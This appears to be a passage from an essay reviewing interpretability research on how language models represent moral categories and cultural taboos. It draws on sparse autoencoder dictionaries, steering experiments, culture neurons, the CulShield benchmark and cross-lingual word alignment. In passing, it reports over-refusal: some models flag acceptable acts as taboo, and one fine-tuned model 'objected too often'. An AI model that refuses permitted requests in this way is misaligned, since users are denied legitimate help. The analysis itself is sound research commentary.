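Real dictionaries behave much like this. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already contained, and some of these resembled several of its latents at once, as composition predicts.

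The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Grindrod calls the argument preliminary because it concerns just two autoencoders. The paper in fact used ten, though from only two small models.

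Natural kinds split too. Leask and colleagues mention that one of the larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Someone who searched the smaller dictionary for one of these elements would have found no latent for it, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model had no concept of it.

### Five moral foundations in fourteen models

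*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to break moral categories into parts. It starts from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral concerns fall into at least five partly separate groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity covers purity, disgust and contamination, so it is the closest of the five to taboo. A rival theory holds that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm.

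The researchers started with a published set of one-sentence scenes, each showing somebody violating a moral foundation. They used GPT-5-mini to write more, bringing the total to 1,325. In one new scene, a teenager laughs loudly at a person fumbling with groceries. In a survey, 39 people rated the new scenes about as wrong as the originals. A sixth group of scenes, used as a control, showed breaches of merely conventional social norms. For each foundation, the researchers built a contrast vector between its scenes and the control group.

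This is a much better control than harmless text, and it matters especially for social kinds, because most breaches of politeness belong in the control group while many taboos belong under sanctity. The moral scenes did not generally score as more negative than the control scenes on a word-list measure of sentiment, so the vectors are unlikely to represent only unpleasant wording. They could still partly represent how serious an offence is. People presumably think it worse to betray a friend than to wear pyjamas to a wedding, and a word list would not detect that difference.

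Yu and colleagues built these vectors in 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Separation is the distance between two sets of scores divided by their typical spread. If both sets follow bell curves of the same width, it is the gap between their averages in standard deviations.

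Across the seven base models and five foundations, the separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Assuming normal distributions with equal variance, that is an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.69, and the paper reports that every case was above 0.55. In the weakest cases, the vectors did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B, the best base model, averaged 0.66. The vectors Scherbakov and colleagues built from stories scored close to 1, but they were tested on other stories of the same kind, which are an easier and less useful test than Reddit posts.

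Even these modest figures somewhat overstate the separation, because for each case the researchers chose the layer where it was largest, judged on the same posts. This helps weak cases most. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers on average, so that posts expressing a foundation scored below the comparison posts. After instruction tuning, this happened in only 4 per cent of layers. The paper also describes the comparison posts as social-norm posts in one place and as non-moral posts in another. If they were non-moral, part of the separation could come from moral talk in general rather than from a particular foundation.

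The researchers conclude that models acquire moral structure from text before anyone trains them to be assistants. Results from the base models support this, but the structure is faint and doesn't have five clear parts. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, with a separation of 0.06 to 0.27. In 12 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups fairness with care.

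Sanctity was distinct from the other moral categories in 12 models. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, its separation from authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority. This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a representation of taboo, since what the models encode about purity and disgust is not just obedience to rules. But sanctity also covers subjects with a distinctive vocabulary, such as religion and bodily contamination, and that vocabulary alone could explain the separation.

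Yu and colleagues present the results as support for the view that morality has several dimensions, but they warn against treating the distances between foundations as a direct test of the theory. The warning seems right, because five sets of scenes will produce five somewhat different vectors under almost any theory of morality.

### What the latents respond to

Public sparse autoencoder dictionaries existed for only four of the 14 models. In every fourth layer, the researchers took the ten latents closest in direction to each moral foundation's vector and searched 50,000 web documents for the texts that activated them most. GPT-5.1 labelled the latents and could mark a latent as unrelated to morality. Three psychology experts and two computer science students checked the latents it had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8 per cent.

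The main example comes from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where care divides into one latent for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. The first responds to passages such as a description of maggots eating a rabbit alive. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the paper's table lists the latent with the number given for it under authority, with a label about organisational management systems. No other label in the table mentions emotional distress, and the closest is for traumatic tragedies and collective suffering. The mismatch may be a numbering error. Care divides more clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, which has one latent for condemnations of bullying and another for definitions of empathy and compassion.

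Many of the labels describe a topic rather than a moral concern. These are all from the same Llama model:

| Foundation | What the latent's label covers | Part of a text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | large-scale suffering and atrocities | the title of a play by Marlowe, *Massacre at Paris* |
| Care | health and disease prevention | advice on avoiding cavities in children's teeth |
| Fairness | the strength and quality of evidence | advice to screen adults for obesity |
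| Authority | assistants and their job titles | "assistant professor" |
| Sanctity | health, immunity and purity from disease | notes on how the body breaks down a drug |

A latent can be close to a foundation's vector because it represents part of the foundation, or because its topic was more common in the foundation's scenes than in the control scenes. The labels don't show which explanation is right. Loyalty had no confidently labelled latents. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of documents they searched, which is plausible for a rare topic.

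A model could have a unified representation of care even if care is spread over many latents. On the arithmetic above, a model with a single care direction would still produce separate latents for care combined with children, with illness and with war. These latents would share a care component, and if care and the topic contributed equally, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with the care direction. If care were instead a bundle of unrelated topics, the latents would have no such common component. Checking for a shared component would therefore be a better test of unity than counting the latents.

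### Steering by questionnaire

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect what the models answer. They steered each model along a foundation's vector and had it rate the items of a standard moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. If p(t) is the probability that the model gives the rating t, its score on an item is

1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

The score rose almost linearly with strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, across seven strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 times the typical length of an activation.

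This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers tried every layer and needed only one to pass. Over a small enough range, almost any smooth response looks like a straight line, and a random direction would give a rising line about half the time. Many random directions might therefore pass in at least one of 32 layers, and the paper doesn't report steering with random directions for comparison. The scores also cover only the matching foundation, so a vector that made a model agree more with every item would pass too.

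The effect is real but modest. The paper gives a slope of 1.42 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the strongest push changes the score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the slope is 2.62, which makes the change about half a point.

A second experiment partly answers the objection about general agreement. The researchers steered the models along the difference between care and authority and gave them a different questionnaire, about personal values. Based on research on people, they expected a push towards care to raise scores for benevolence and lower those for tradition and conformity. Scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76 per cent). The scoring subtracts each model's average rating, so a tendency to agree with everything can't explain this result. But the six measures overlap, so the 84 cases amount to fewer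 than 84 independent tests. On a seventh measure, political ideology, only four of the 14 models moved in the predicted direction.

The researchers repeated the first experiment, replacing each vector with the sum of the directions of the ten sparse latents closest to it. In 17 of 20 cases, the sum had at least as large an effect as the original vector when both were scaled to the same length, and often a much larger one. The gain was clearest for authority and loyalty in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where the original vectors had little effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had partly merged these two foundations with social norms, so subtracting the control group also removed part of the signal for the foundations.

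So the latents do affect the answers, whatever their labels, but they also affected other abilities more than the original vectors did. The ten latents lowered this Llama model's score on a general knowledge test by up to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the original vectors. The researchers chose the latents for their similarity to the vector and then added them together, so the result does not identify any one latent as the model's unit for a foundation. Steering with each latent separately would help show whether they have the same effect.

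A rating is also only a statement about values, so a model that rates compassion as more important may give the same advice as before to someone who is being bullied. All the material was in English and organised by one theory. The study didn't include the same analysis of natural kinds such as "animal" or "metal", so we can't tell whether care is unusually fragmented.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

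Any such comparison would also depend on the dictionary. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites several studies in which repeated training runs produced different dictionaries. If a latent for taboo appears in one run but not in the next, both its presence and its absence are poor evidence about the model.

The type of autoencoder matters as well. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each type makes assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, and can miss concepts that don't fit:

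| Type | How it separates concepts | Latents per input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | by a flat boundary | can vary |
| TopK | by angle | fixed at k |

The encoder formula given earlier is the ReLU type, and JumpReLU adds a minimum strength. TopK's fixed k suits a model in which every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. If gold took up one dimension and taboo took up five, a TopK dictionary might represent gold well and taboo badly, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference between natural and social kinds.

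Yu and colleagues found that the latents were closest to the fairness and loyalty vectors in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but closest to care and sanctity in the instruction-tuned version. They attribute the change to instruction tuning. But the two dictionaries came from different groups, which used different training text and different rules for choosing the active latents, and either difference could have contributed.

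A more basic difficulty is that some concepts may not be single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied concepts that form curved regions in a model's activations, such as the circle of weekdays. An autoencoder can represent a curved region compactly, with a few latents that are all active everywhere on it, or it can tile the region, with each latent covering one stretch. They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping latents jointly represented a concept. For calendar years, some latents were active for a particular decade and others for years ending in a particular digit.

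Tiling would explain some of the instability between runs. Suppose a model places acts along a curve from frowned upon to unthinkable. One dictionary might divide the curve into three stretches and another into five, with the boundaries in different places. Both could reconstruct the activations well, and neither would have a latent for the whole range. A researcher who looked at the latents one at a time would see several narrow concepts instead of the model's single graded concept.

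To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents come on together and which exclude each other. They used a model from physics in which each latent is a switch s<sub>i</sub>, equal to 1 when on and −1 when off. The probability of a pattern of switches is proportional to

exp( Σ J<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>i</sub> s<sub>j</sub> + Σ h<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub> )

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. After accounting for all the other latents, J<sub>ij</sub> is positive if two latents tend to activate together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. h<sub>i</sub> accounts for how often a latent is active overall. Latents with strong positive or negative links are likely to cover the same region.

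The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias from one dictionary. Temperature does not depend on what anyone thinks, while political bias is a social concept, and calling something biased is usually a criticism. This is therefore a rare case of the same method finding both kinds of concept in the same model, and it suggests that a social, evaluative concept can have a coherent region. However, the evidence is mostly pictures, with no score for how coherent each group is. The researchers call the method an unreliable workaround because some latents respond to several things at once.

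Similar directions were a poor guide to which latents belonged together, partly because latents with similar directions may never be active at the same time. The combined food taboo latent, for example, has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, but the two are never active together if the encoder keeps them apart. Costa and Tolooshams propose a measure that multiplies the cosine of two latents by how often and how strongly they are active together. It would be zero for the two taboo latents. Yu and colleagues chose their latents by direction alone. Looking at which of their ten care latents are active together might show whether the ten tile one region or belong to ten separate topics.

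### Looking up omens

None of the roughly 70 labels that Yu and colleagues list for the four models mentions omens, superstition or taboo. The closest labels are under sanctity, such as Bible lessons for children and praise of pious women. This is weak evidence, because the researchers were looking for moral foundations and kept only latents close to the vectors for those foundations.

Grindrod's paper includes a random sample of 25 labels from a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, among them salt, roofs, air conditioning and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. The closest to an omen is a latent for mystical or spiritual experiences and how they transform people. Each layer has about 16,000 latents, so a sample of 25 is too small to show whether an omen latent exists, but it gives an idea of how narrow and miscellaneous the entries are.

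Searching a whole dictionary by label would still be unreliable. A latent for food taboos might be labelled "religious dietary rules", and one labelled "taboo" might not respond to food taboos. It would be better to run descriptions of many different omens through the model, along with descriptions of the same things, such as owls and mirrors, in ordinary settings, and record which latents respond only to the omens. Kialy and colleagues used a similar approach for slang. If no single latent covered the omens, a researcher could then check whether a small group did.

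### Meaning in the parts or in the whole

The search assumes that a latent could be all or part of the model's concept of an omen. Sparse autoencoders seem to suggest that the meaning of "king" is a sum of parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod doubts that latents are parts of meanings at all. The alternative is holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. In a language model, these relations appear as distances, so "king" is near "queen" and "prince" and far from "breakfast".

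Grindrod argues that rebuilding an activation from latents does not show that the latents are parts of its meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable. One could rebuild many words from a shared stock of columns, but two words that share a column need not have any meaning in common.

The latents also don't look like the basic parts that sparse autoencoders are supposed to find. In an early dictionary, four latents account for most of the activation for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest by far responds to forms of the word "grow". The others respond to endings in "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. Breaking "growing" down mainly into "grow" explains little about it. A dictionary with 34 million entries also has more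 entries than English has words, which is strange for a set of basic parts.

Jerry Fodor raised an older problem for theories of this kind. If "coloured" is part of the meaning of "red", removing it should leave something behind, but nobody can say what red without colour would be. In the imaginary network with one number for prohibition and another for revulsion, however, removing prohibition from taboo leaves a coherent category of acts that are revolting but allowed. An evaluative social category could therefore be easier to take apart than a simple physical one, although real taboos may not divide so neatly.

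Grindrod concludes that latents are better understood as further items in the network of meanings, alongside words. This requires latents to be separate and countable, and Grindrod argues that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". The argument is convincing for salt but less so for temperature or political bias, if Bhalla and colleagues are right that these form continuous regions. Grindrod allows some exceptions, such as "tall".

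On a holistic view, a concept is less sharply separated from its surface correlates than the bundle hypothesis assumes. The links from "taboo" to "forbidden" and "unclean" would be part of how the model represents taboo, and the links from "gold" to "ring" and "yellow" would be part of how it represents gold.

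## One taboo concept or a list for each culture

A green hat is a bad present for a man in China because it implies that his wife is unfaithful. In Saudi Arabia it has a positive, even holy, meaning, as He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*. Whether an act is taboo depends on the group and the situation. The group can be smaller than a nation. For example, their collection includes a taboo against eating horse, mule and donkey meat that applies to the Tu people within China. The situation can also be narrow. The rule in some places that a man should wait for a woman to extend her hand applies only to greetings.

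Natural categories can also be relational. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, whatever anyone believes. But a taboo detector needs information about the country, while a gold detector doesn't, because whether something is gold doesn't vary by country.

As with hedges and strangers in the case of politeness, adding up separate scores for the two cues isn't enough, and a second present shows why. Wine is an ordinary present in China but a bad one in Saudi Arabia. Let u be the score for a present, v the score for a country and t the threshold above which the network treats the present as taboo. To get all four cases right, it would need

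u(hat) + v(China) > t and u(wine) + v(Saudi Arabia) > t

u(hat) + v(Saudi Arabia) < t and u(wine) + v(China) < t

The first line implies that the four scores add up to more than 2t, but the second implies that they add up to less than 2t, so the network has to compute the combination of present and country somewhere.

### What each arrangement predicts

A model could represent taboos by combining a general concept of taboo with a culture. Or it could store a separate set of associations for each culture, with green hats under China and wine under Saudi Arabia, and nothing in common between the entries.

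A network with a single concept of taboo would still need some lists of what each culture considers taboo. It couldn't work out from the general concept that green hats are insulting in China, because the insult comes from a Chinese idiom. But the entries in its lists would all connect to a common representation of what a taboo involves, such as shock, avoidance and apology, while the entries in a network with only separate lists would not.

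Suppose a prompt describes an invented island where nobody may whistle after dark. A model with a general concept should predict that a visitor who whistles at night will shock people and ought to apologise. A model with only separate lists has no entry for the island. The arrangements also differ in what should happen when researchers remove neurons:

| Neurons removed | General concept plus a culture | Separate lists |
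|---|---|---|
| Those for Chinese customs | Chinese taboos suffer | Chinese taboos suffer |
| Those for taboo in general | taboos suffer in every culture | no such neurons exist |

Damage confined to one culture therefore can't tell us which arrangement a model uses.

### Neurons for one culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to one culture more than to others. They used text from six cultures, associated with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and measured how often each neuron was active on each. After scaling the six frequencies to add up to 1, they calculated the entropy

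H = −Σ p<sub>m</sub> ln p<sub>m</sub>

where p<sub>m</sub> is the share for culture m. A neuron that is active on 30 per cent of the Danish text and 1 per cent of each of the others has an entropy of 0.64. One that is equally active on all six has the maximum, ln 6, or 1.79. They kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

To separate culture from language, they used the same method on Wikipedia articles to find language neurons, then removed these from the culture set. On average, 57 per cent of the culture neurons remained. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

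Switching off a culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting text from that culture and had little effect on the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons left after the subtraction accounted for about 76 per cent of the damage. Switching off equal numbers of random neurons had almost no effect, so the damage was not merely due to the number of neurons lost. It could still be due to the style of the culture texts, which included proverbs, poetry, slang and dialect that are rare in Wikipedia. A neuron for colloquial German could therefore remain after the subtraction and be mistaken for a neuron for German culture.

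Namazifard and Galke found no neurons common to all six cultures and took this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method nearly guarantees this result. A neuron for taboo in general would be active for every culture, so it would have high entropy and they would have discarded it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted the entropy method to latents. They kept latents that were active on more than 10 per cent of the tokens and at least 98 per cent of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in any of 14 others. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million latents qualified. Suppressing a language's latents mainly harmed prediction in that language, which rules out general damage to the model, and it harmed other languages less than suppressing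 language neurons did. Strengthening the latents could switch the output to their language, though strengthening them too much often made it incoherent.

The labels of these latents describe only the texts that activate them most, which may be why some appear to represent culture as well as language. At least two of the Korean latents have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but the selection rule requires them to be active on nearly every Korean example, and few of those can be about the king. The rule would also exclude a latent for taboos, because most sentences in any language have nothing to do with taboos.

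### Neurons that cultures share

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) selected neurons by their effect on answers. If n is a neuron's value and P is the probability the model gives to the right answer, the neuron's score is

n × ∂P/∂n

which is roughly how far P would fall if n were set to zero. They calculated these scores on multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries, and saved the questions about education, family and holidays for testing.

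Two controls removed neurons that had high scores for the wrong reasons. The researchers subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question, since a neuron that helps there is only helping with the format. They also dropped the top neurons on a reading exercise in which the answer was always a country named in the passage, because these may respond only to country names. The "culture-general" neurons that remained made up less than 1 per cent of the total in each of six models. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, with accuracy in per cent except for survey values, which have a score out of 100:

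| Test | Intact | Culture-general neurons off | Random neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge, new topics | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 25.0 |
| Other cultural knowledge | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 25.0 |
| Etiquette | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Survey values | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| Common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 20.0 |
| Whether a text answers a question | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 50.0 |

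The researchers selected these neurons using only factual questions, yet switching them off also lowered scores for etiquette and values. When they selected neurons using etiquette stories instead, scores for factual knowledge fell too, so knowledge and values share at least some neurons. In Phi-4 and Falcon3 10B, however, the score for values rose slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, common-sense accuracy fell from 76.7 to 52.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent when they switched off random neurons, so the damage extended well beyond culture.

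Results from single neurons weaken this evidence for a general concept. The highest-scoring culture-general neuron in Gemma 3 12B helped with only 29 per cent of the questions examined, and these came from many topics and countries. A neuron that signalled "local custom matters here" should help with most of the questions. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold particular pieces of knowledge. If a model stored a separate list for each country but the lists shared many neurons, switching those neurons off would lower performance on questions about every country, just as losing a general concept would.

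The lists seem to overlap most for related countries. Switching off the neurons selected for Mexico harmed answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain next, on average across the six models. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoder latents. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a latent for olives and olive oil, and a latent for tea was active for 18 of 22 countries. But olives and tea are topics, and a model can associate tea with England without representing any rule about how to serve it.

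The two neuron studies also found culture neurons in different layers, mainly the upper ones with the entropy method and the early and middle ones with the method based on answers. Yamamoto and colleagues tried the entropy method on Gemma 3 12B and could not reproduce the earlier result, and the neurons it selected had almost no effect on their tests. The team suggests that such neurons respond mainly to a culture's typical wording, which would affect text prediction more than answers to questions.

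### A vector from other cultures

Stronger evidence for something general comes from Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They built a contrast vector for each of five countries from prompts with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey". They then averaged the vectors for four countries and used the average to steer Gemma 2 9B on questions for the fifth. The figures show how often the model chose the answer that fitted the local culture, in per cent:

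| Questions for | No steering | Average of the other four | Country stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 91.3 |
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 89.5 |
| United States | 59.9 | 66.4 | 89.5 |

The vector that made the answers more Russian was built without any prompts about Russia. It also helped with the questions for the United States, where the American option was correct, and produced a similar gain when the options came from several different cultures. This suggests that the vector did more than push the model away from the one American option in each question.

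The vector seems to make the model rely more on whatever culture the prompt implies. That is a general operation combined with a culture, as the first arrangement requires, but it isn't a concept of taboo. Many of the questions were about which first name or city was more likely, and having an unusual name for a place doesn't break a taboo.

### Taboos that models know and break

CulShield, a benchmark by He and colleagues, tests taboos themselves. It contains 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. GPT-4o extracted candidates from websites, the researchers kept those with an authoritative source or at least two independent mentions, and three experts checked the selection. In each of three languages, the benchmark has 6,889 direct questions, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. Another 4,547 questions change a detail, such as the country, so that the act becomes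 acceptable. The other 4,415 hide the taboo in an ordinary request, such as one for help with a card to go with the hat. GPT-4o judged whether replies to these requests were offensive, and its judgments largely matched those of human judges.

These are some of the English results, in per cent:

| Model | Direct questions right | Acceptable acts treated as taboo | Violating replies to hidden taboos |
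|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 | 10.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.1 | 19.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 76.3 | 13.2 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2 | 29.3 | 82.3 |
| PolyLM 13B | 45.3 | 41.7 | 92.2 |

The first two columns give a rough test of whether a model treats taboo as a relation between a present and a culture. A model with a single list of bad presents would flag the green hat about equally often in both countries. The two figures are nearly the same for PolyLM, an older multilingual model, but 60 points apart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini therefore usually takes the country into account when someone asks directly.

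It rarely does so when the taboo is hidden. If the percentages are shares of the same set of taboos, Gemini 2.5 Pro must both identify and violate at least 71 + 87 − 100 = 58 per cent of them. He et al. matched the answers taboo by taboo for two other models. In English, GPT-4o-mini identified but violated 68 per cent of the taboos, and identified and respected 27 per cent. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 63 and 29 per cent.

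Those figures probably overstate the models' knowledge. They put GPT-4o-mini's knowledge at 95 per cent of the taboos, although it answered only 76 per cent of the direct questions correctly. There were about three direct questions per taboo, and someone guessing on three yes-or-no questions has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one right. If one right answer counted as knowledge of a taboo, much of the measured knowledge could be luck.

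Missing knowledge still doesn't explain the violations well. Several models broke taboos more often when the culture was close to that of the question's language. For GPT-4o-mini in English, the correlation between cultural distance and violations was −0.47. Yet the three models whose knowledge the researchers compared by region did relatively well on direct questions about English-speaking countries. If missing knowledge were the main cause, violations should be less common for cultures close to that of the question's language.

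None of these models is current as of December 2026, and nobody seems to have published CulShield results for the strongest models now available. The closest newer evidence is from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen 3.5 27B alongside Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Its 9,261 situations from 75 countries concern ordinary norms, such as whether an Indonesian host should open a present straight away (the documented answer is no). With only the country named, Qwen chose correctly between two options 87 per cent of the time, but gave advice that fitted the norm only 75 per cent of the time. For Llama the figures were 76 and 58 per cent. Guessing gets half of the two-option questions right, so these figures overstate the gap between what the models know and what they advise.

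### Missing, or not called on

Arif and colleagues also tested directly whether a model that gives a wrong answer still contains the right one. They added a false statement to the prompt, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of answers matching the real norm fell to 18 per cent for Llama, 16 for Gemma and 43 for Qwen. They then blocked information from the false statement from reaching the rest of the computation. Among situations that the models had answered correctly from the country alone, this raised the share of right answers from 26 to 89 per cent in Llama and from 18 to 86 per cent in Gemma. Blocking an equally long piece of the description did not help. Where the models had been wrong from the start, blocking the false statement added only 7 points in Llama and 19 in Gemma.

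In most of these cases, then, the knowledge was present but the false statement overrode it. When the user merely expressed doubt about the statement, the share of right answers rose to 43, 60 and 91 per cent in the three models.

The training results are consistent with the models having a general skill that they apply to separate facts. The researchers trained the models on examples from 67 countries, including some in which the right response was to correct a false norm. On eight countries left out of training, the share of right answers when the prompt included a false norm rose from 17 to 86 per cent in Llama, from 16 to 88 in Gemma and from 47 to 93 in Qwen. The models had learned how to treat a doubtful claim about any country. But when the prompt gave only the country, no model got above 79 per cent, whichever training it had.

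He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on other hidden taboos, which cut its violating replies from 68 to 22 per cent of the questions. But its accuracy on direct questions fell from 76 to 69 per cent because it now objected too often. Adding questions about people's values to the training largely fixed this. The training answers also stated facts about taboos, so the model may have learned some new taboos as well as the habit of applying them.

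In other cases the knowledge may be missing or hard for the model to access. Khanuja and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with each country's latents and compared the resulting stories with those from a prompt that named the country. For Thailand, judges found the steered story truer to the culture in 19 of 25 comparisons and the prompted one in 3. For Egypt, they favored the steered story in 5 and the prompted one in 11. Testing in English may also miss some of what a model knows. Across about 80 models, *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that models generally access local knowledge better in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language often hides this advantage.

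A prompt with a hidden taboo, unlike one with a false norm, contains no claim for the model to reject. If the model breaks the taboo, either its representation of the taboo never became active, or it did but the user's request had more influence on the output. To distinguish these cases, researchers could train a probe on pairs of direct questions that differ only in the country, then read its score while the model responds to the request for a card. A low score would suggest that the representation was inactive, and a high score that it was active but the model wrote the card anyway.

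## Whether categories keep their place across languages

Since 2020, several groups have compared translated words across dozens of languages. Their results give little support to the prediction that words for natural kinds keep roughly the same position relative to other words in every language, while the positions of words for social kinds vary. The prediction rests on the idea that the world determines natural kinds and custom determines social ones.

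Even before these studies, there was reason to doubt that natural kinds would keep their place across languages. The models learn about words from text, which reflects how people treat dogs as well as what dogs are like. Dogs have the same anatomy everywhere, but some people herd sheep with them, some keep them as pets and some consider them unclean.

### Comparing words from different languages

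If someone trains one word embedding model on English and another on French, the two sets of coordinates have nothing to do with each other, because each training run lays out its space in an arbitrary orientation. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, get round this by comparing neighbours. They find the 100 words closest to a given word, translate all of them, and compare the similarities in the two languages. Three of their figures for "beautiful" and the French "beau" show how this works:

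| English neighbour | Similarity to "beautiful" | French translation | Similarity to "beau" |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | multicolore | 0.22 |
| love | 0.53 | aimer | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | fin | 0.20 |

The correlation between the two columns of figures is only 0.16. The French figures are all lower, but that alone would not reduce the correlation, which would have been 1 if they had been 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21. The full calculation uses all 100 neighbours, repeats the procedure from French to English and averages the two correlations.

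The other common approach is to turn one space until it lines up with the other. If the rows of X and Y hold the coordinates of the same words in the two spaces, the method looks for the W that makes

|XW − Y|, subject to WᵀW = I

as small as possible. The condition means that W can rotate or reflect the space but can't stretch it, so all distances within it stay the same. Suppose that "dog" and "stone" lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one language and at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in another. A quarter turn matches both pairs exactly. The real test is a word that played no part in the fitting. If "owl" lies at (0.8, 0.6) in the first language, the quarter turn takes it to (−0.6, 0.8). If the second language actually has its owl at (−0.96, 0.28), the cosine between the two positions is 0.8, so the owl has moved relative to dogs and stones.

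A model trained on many languages at once needs no such turn, because all its words already share a space.

### Numbers first, feathers last

Thompson and colleagues compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages from 10 families, using vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. These are some of the scores:

| Words | Alignment |
|---|---|
| the best group: numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
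| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

Two sets of English vectors trained on different texts scored only 0.53 on average, so the score for "dog" is fairly high. But the natural kinds are far below the top, and the gap between "dog" and "feather" is twice the gap between "dog" and the lowest score in the best group. Actions and artefacts also aligned much less well than numbers. Whether a word was concrete or abstract made no significant difference.

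The best-aligned group mixes social kinds with categories that are not purely social. A week exists only by convention, but being a daughter is partly a biological relation, and few philosophers would say that the number five depends on custom, although counting in tens does. The result is therefore clearer evidence against the first half of the prediction, that natural kinds align especially well, than for any claim about social kinds.

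The differences between languages follow a pattern, so noise in the vectors can't explain all of them. Words aligned better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, as measured by 92 traits such as marriage customs and ways of getting food. This held even after the researchers controlled for geography and shared linguistic history. The link was among the strongest for food, time and animals, and among the weakest for emotion and basic actions. A stronger link for animal words than for emotion words is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if nature fixed their place.

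The measure is imperfect. Its scores correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations are in meaning.

### Concrete words

*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) later found the effect of concreteness that Thompson and colleagues had not. The researchers sorted words into ten groups from most abstract to most concrete. They measured the distance between every pair of words within each group in each of 35 languages, then checked how well the distances agreed between languages. Agreement was higher for more concrete groups, with a correlation of 0.82 between concreteness and agreement across the ten groups for Wikipedia text.

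Machine translation could have produced some of this, since the researchers used Google Translate, which may handle "hammer" better than "injustice". They also analysed 38,500 essays written in English by learners from the same 35 language backgrounds, which needed no translation. The correlation for those essays was 0.78, so translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

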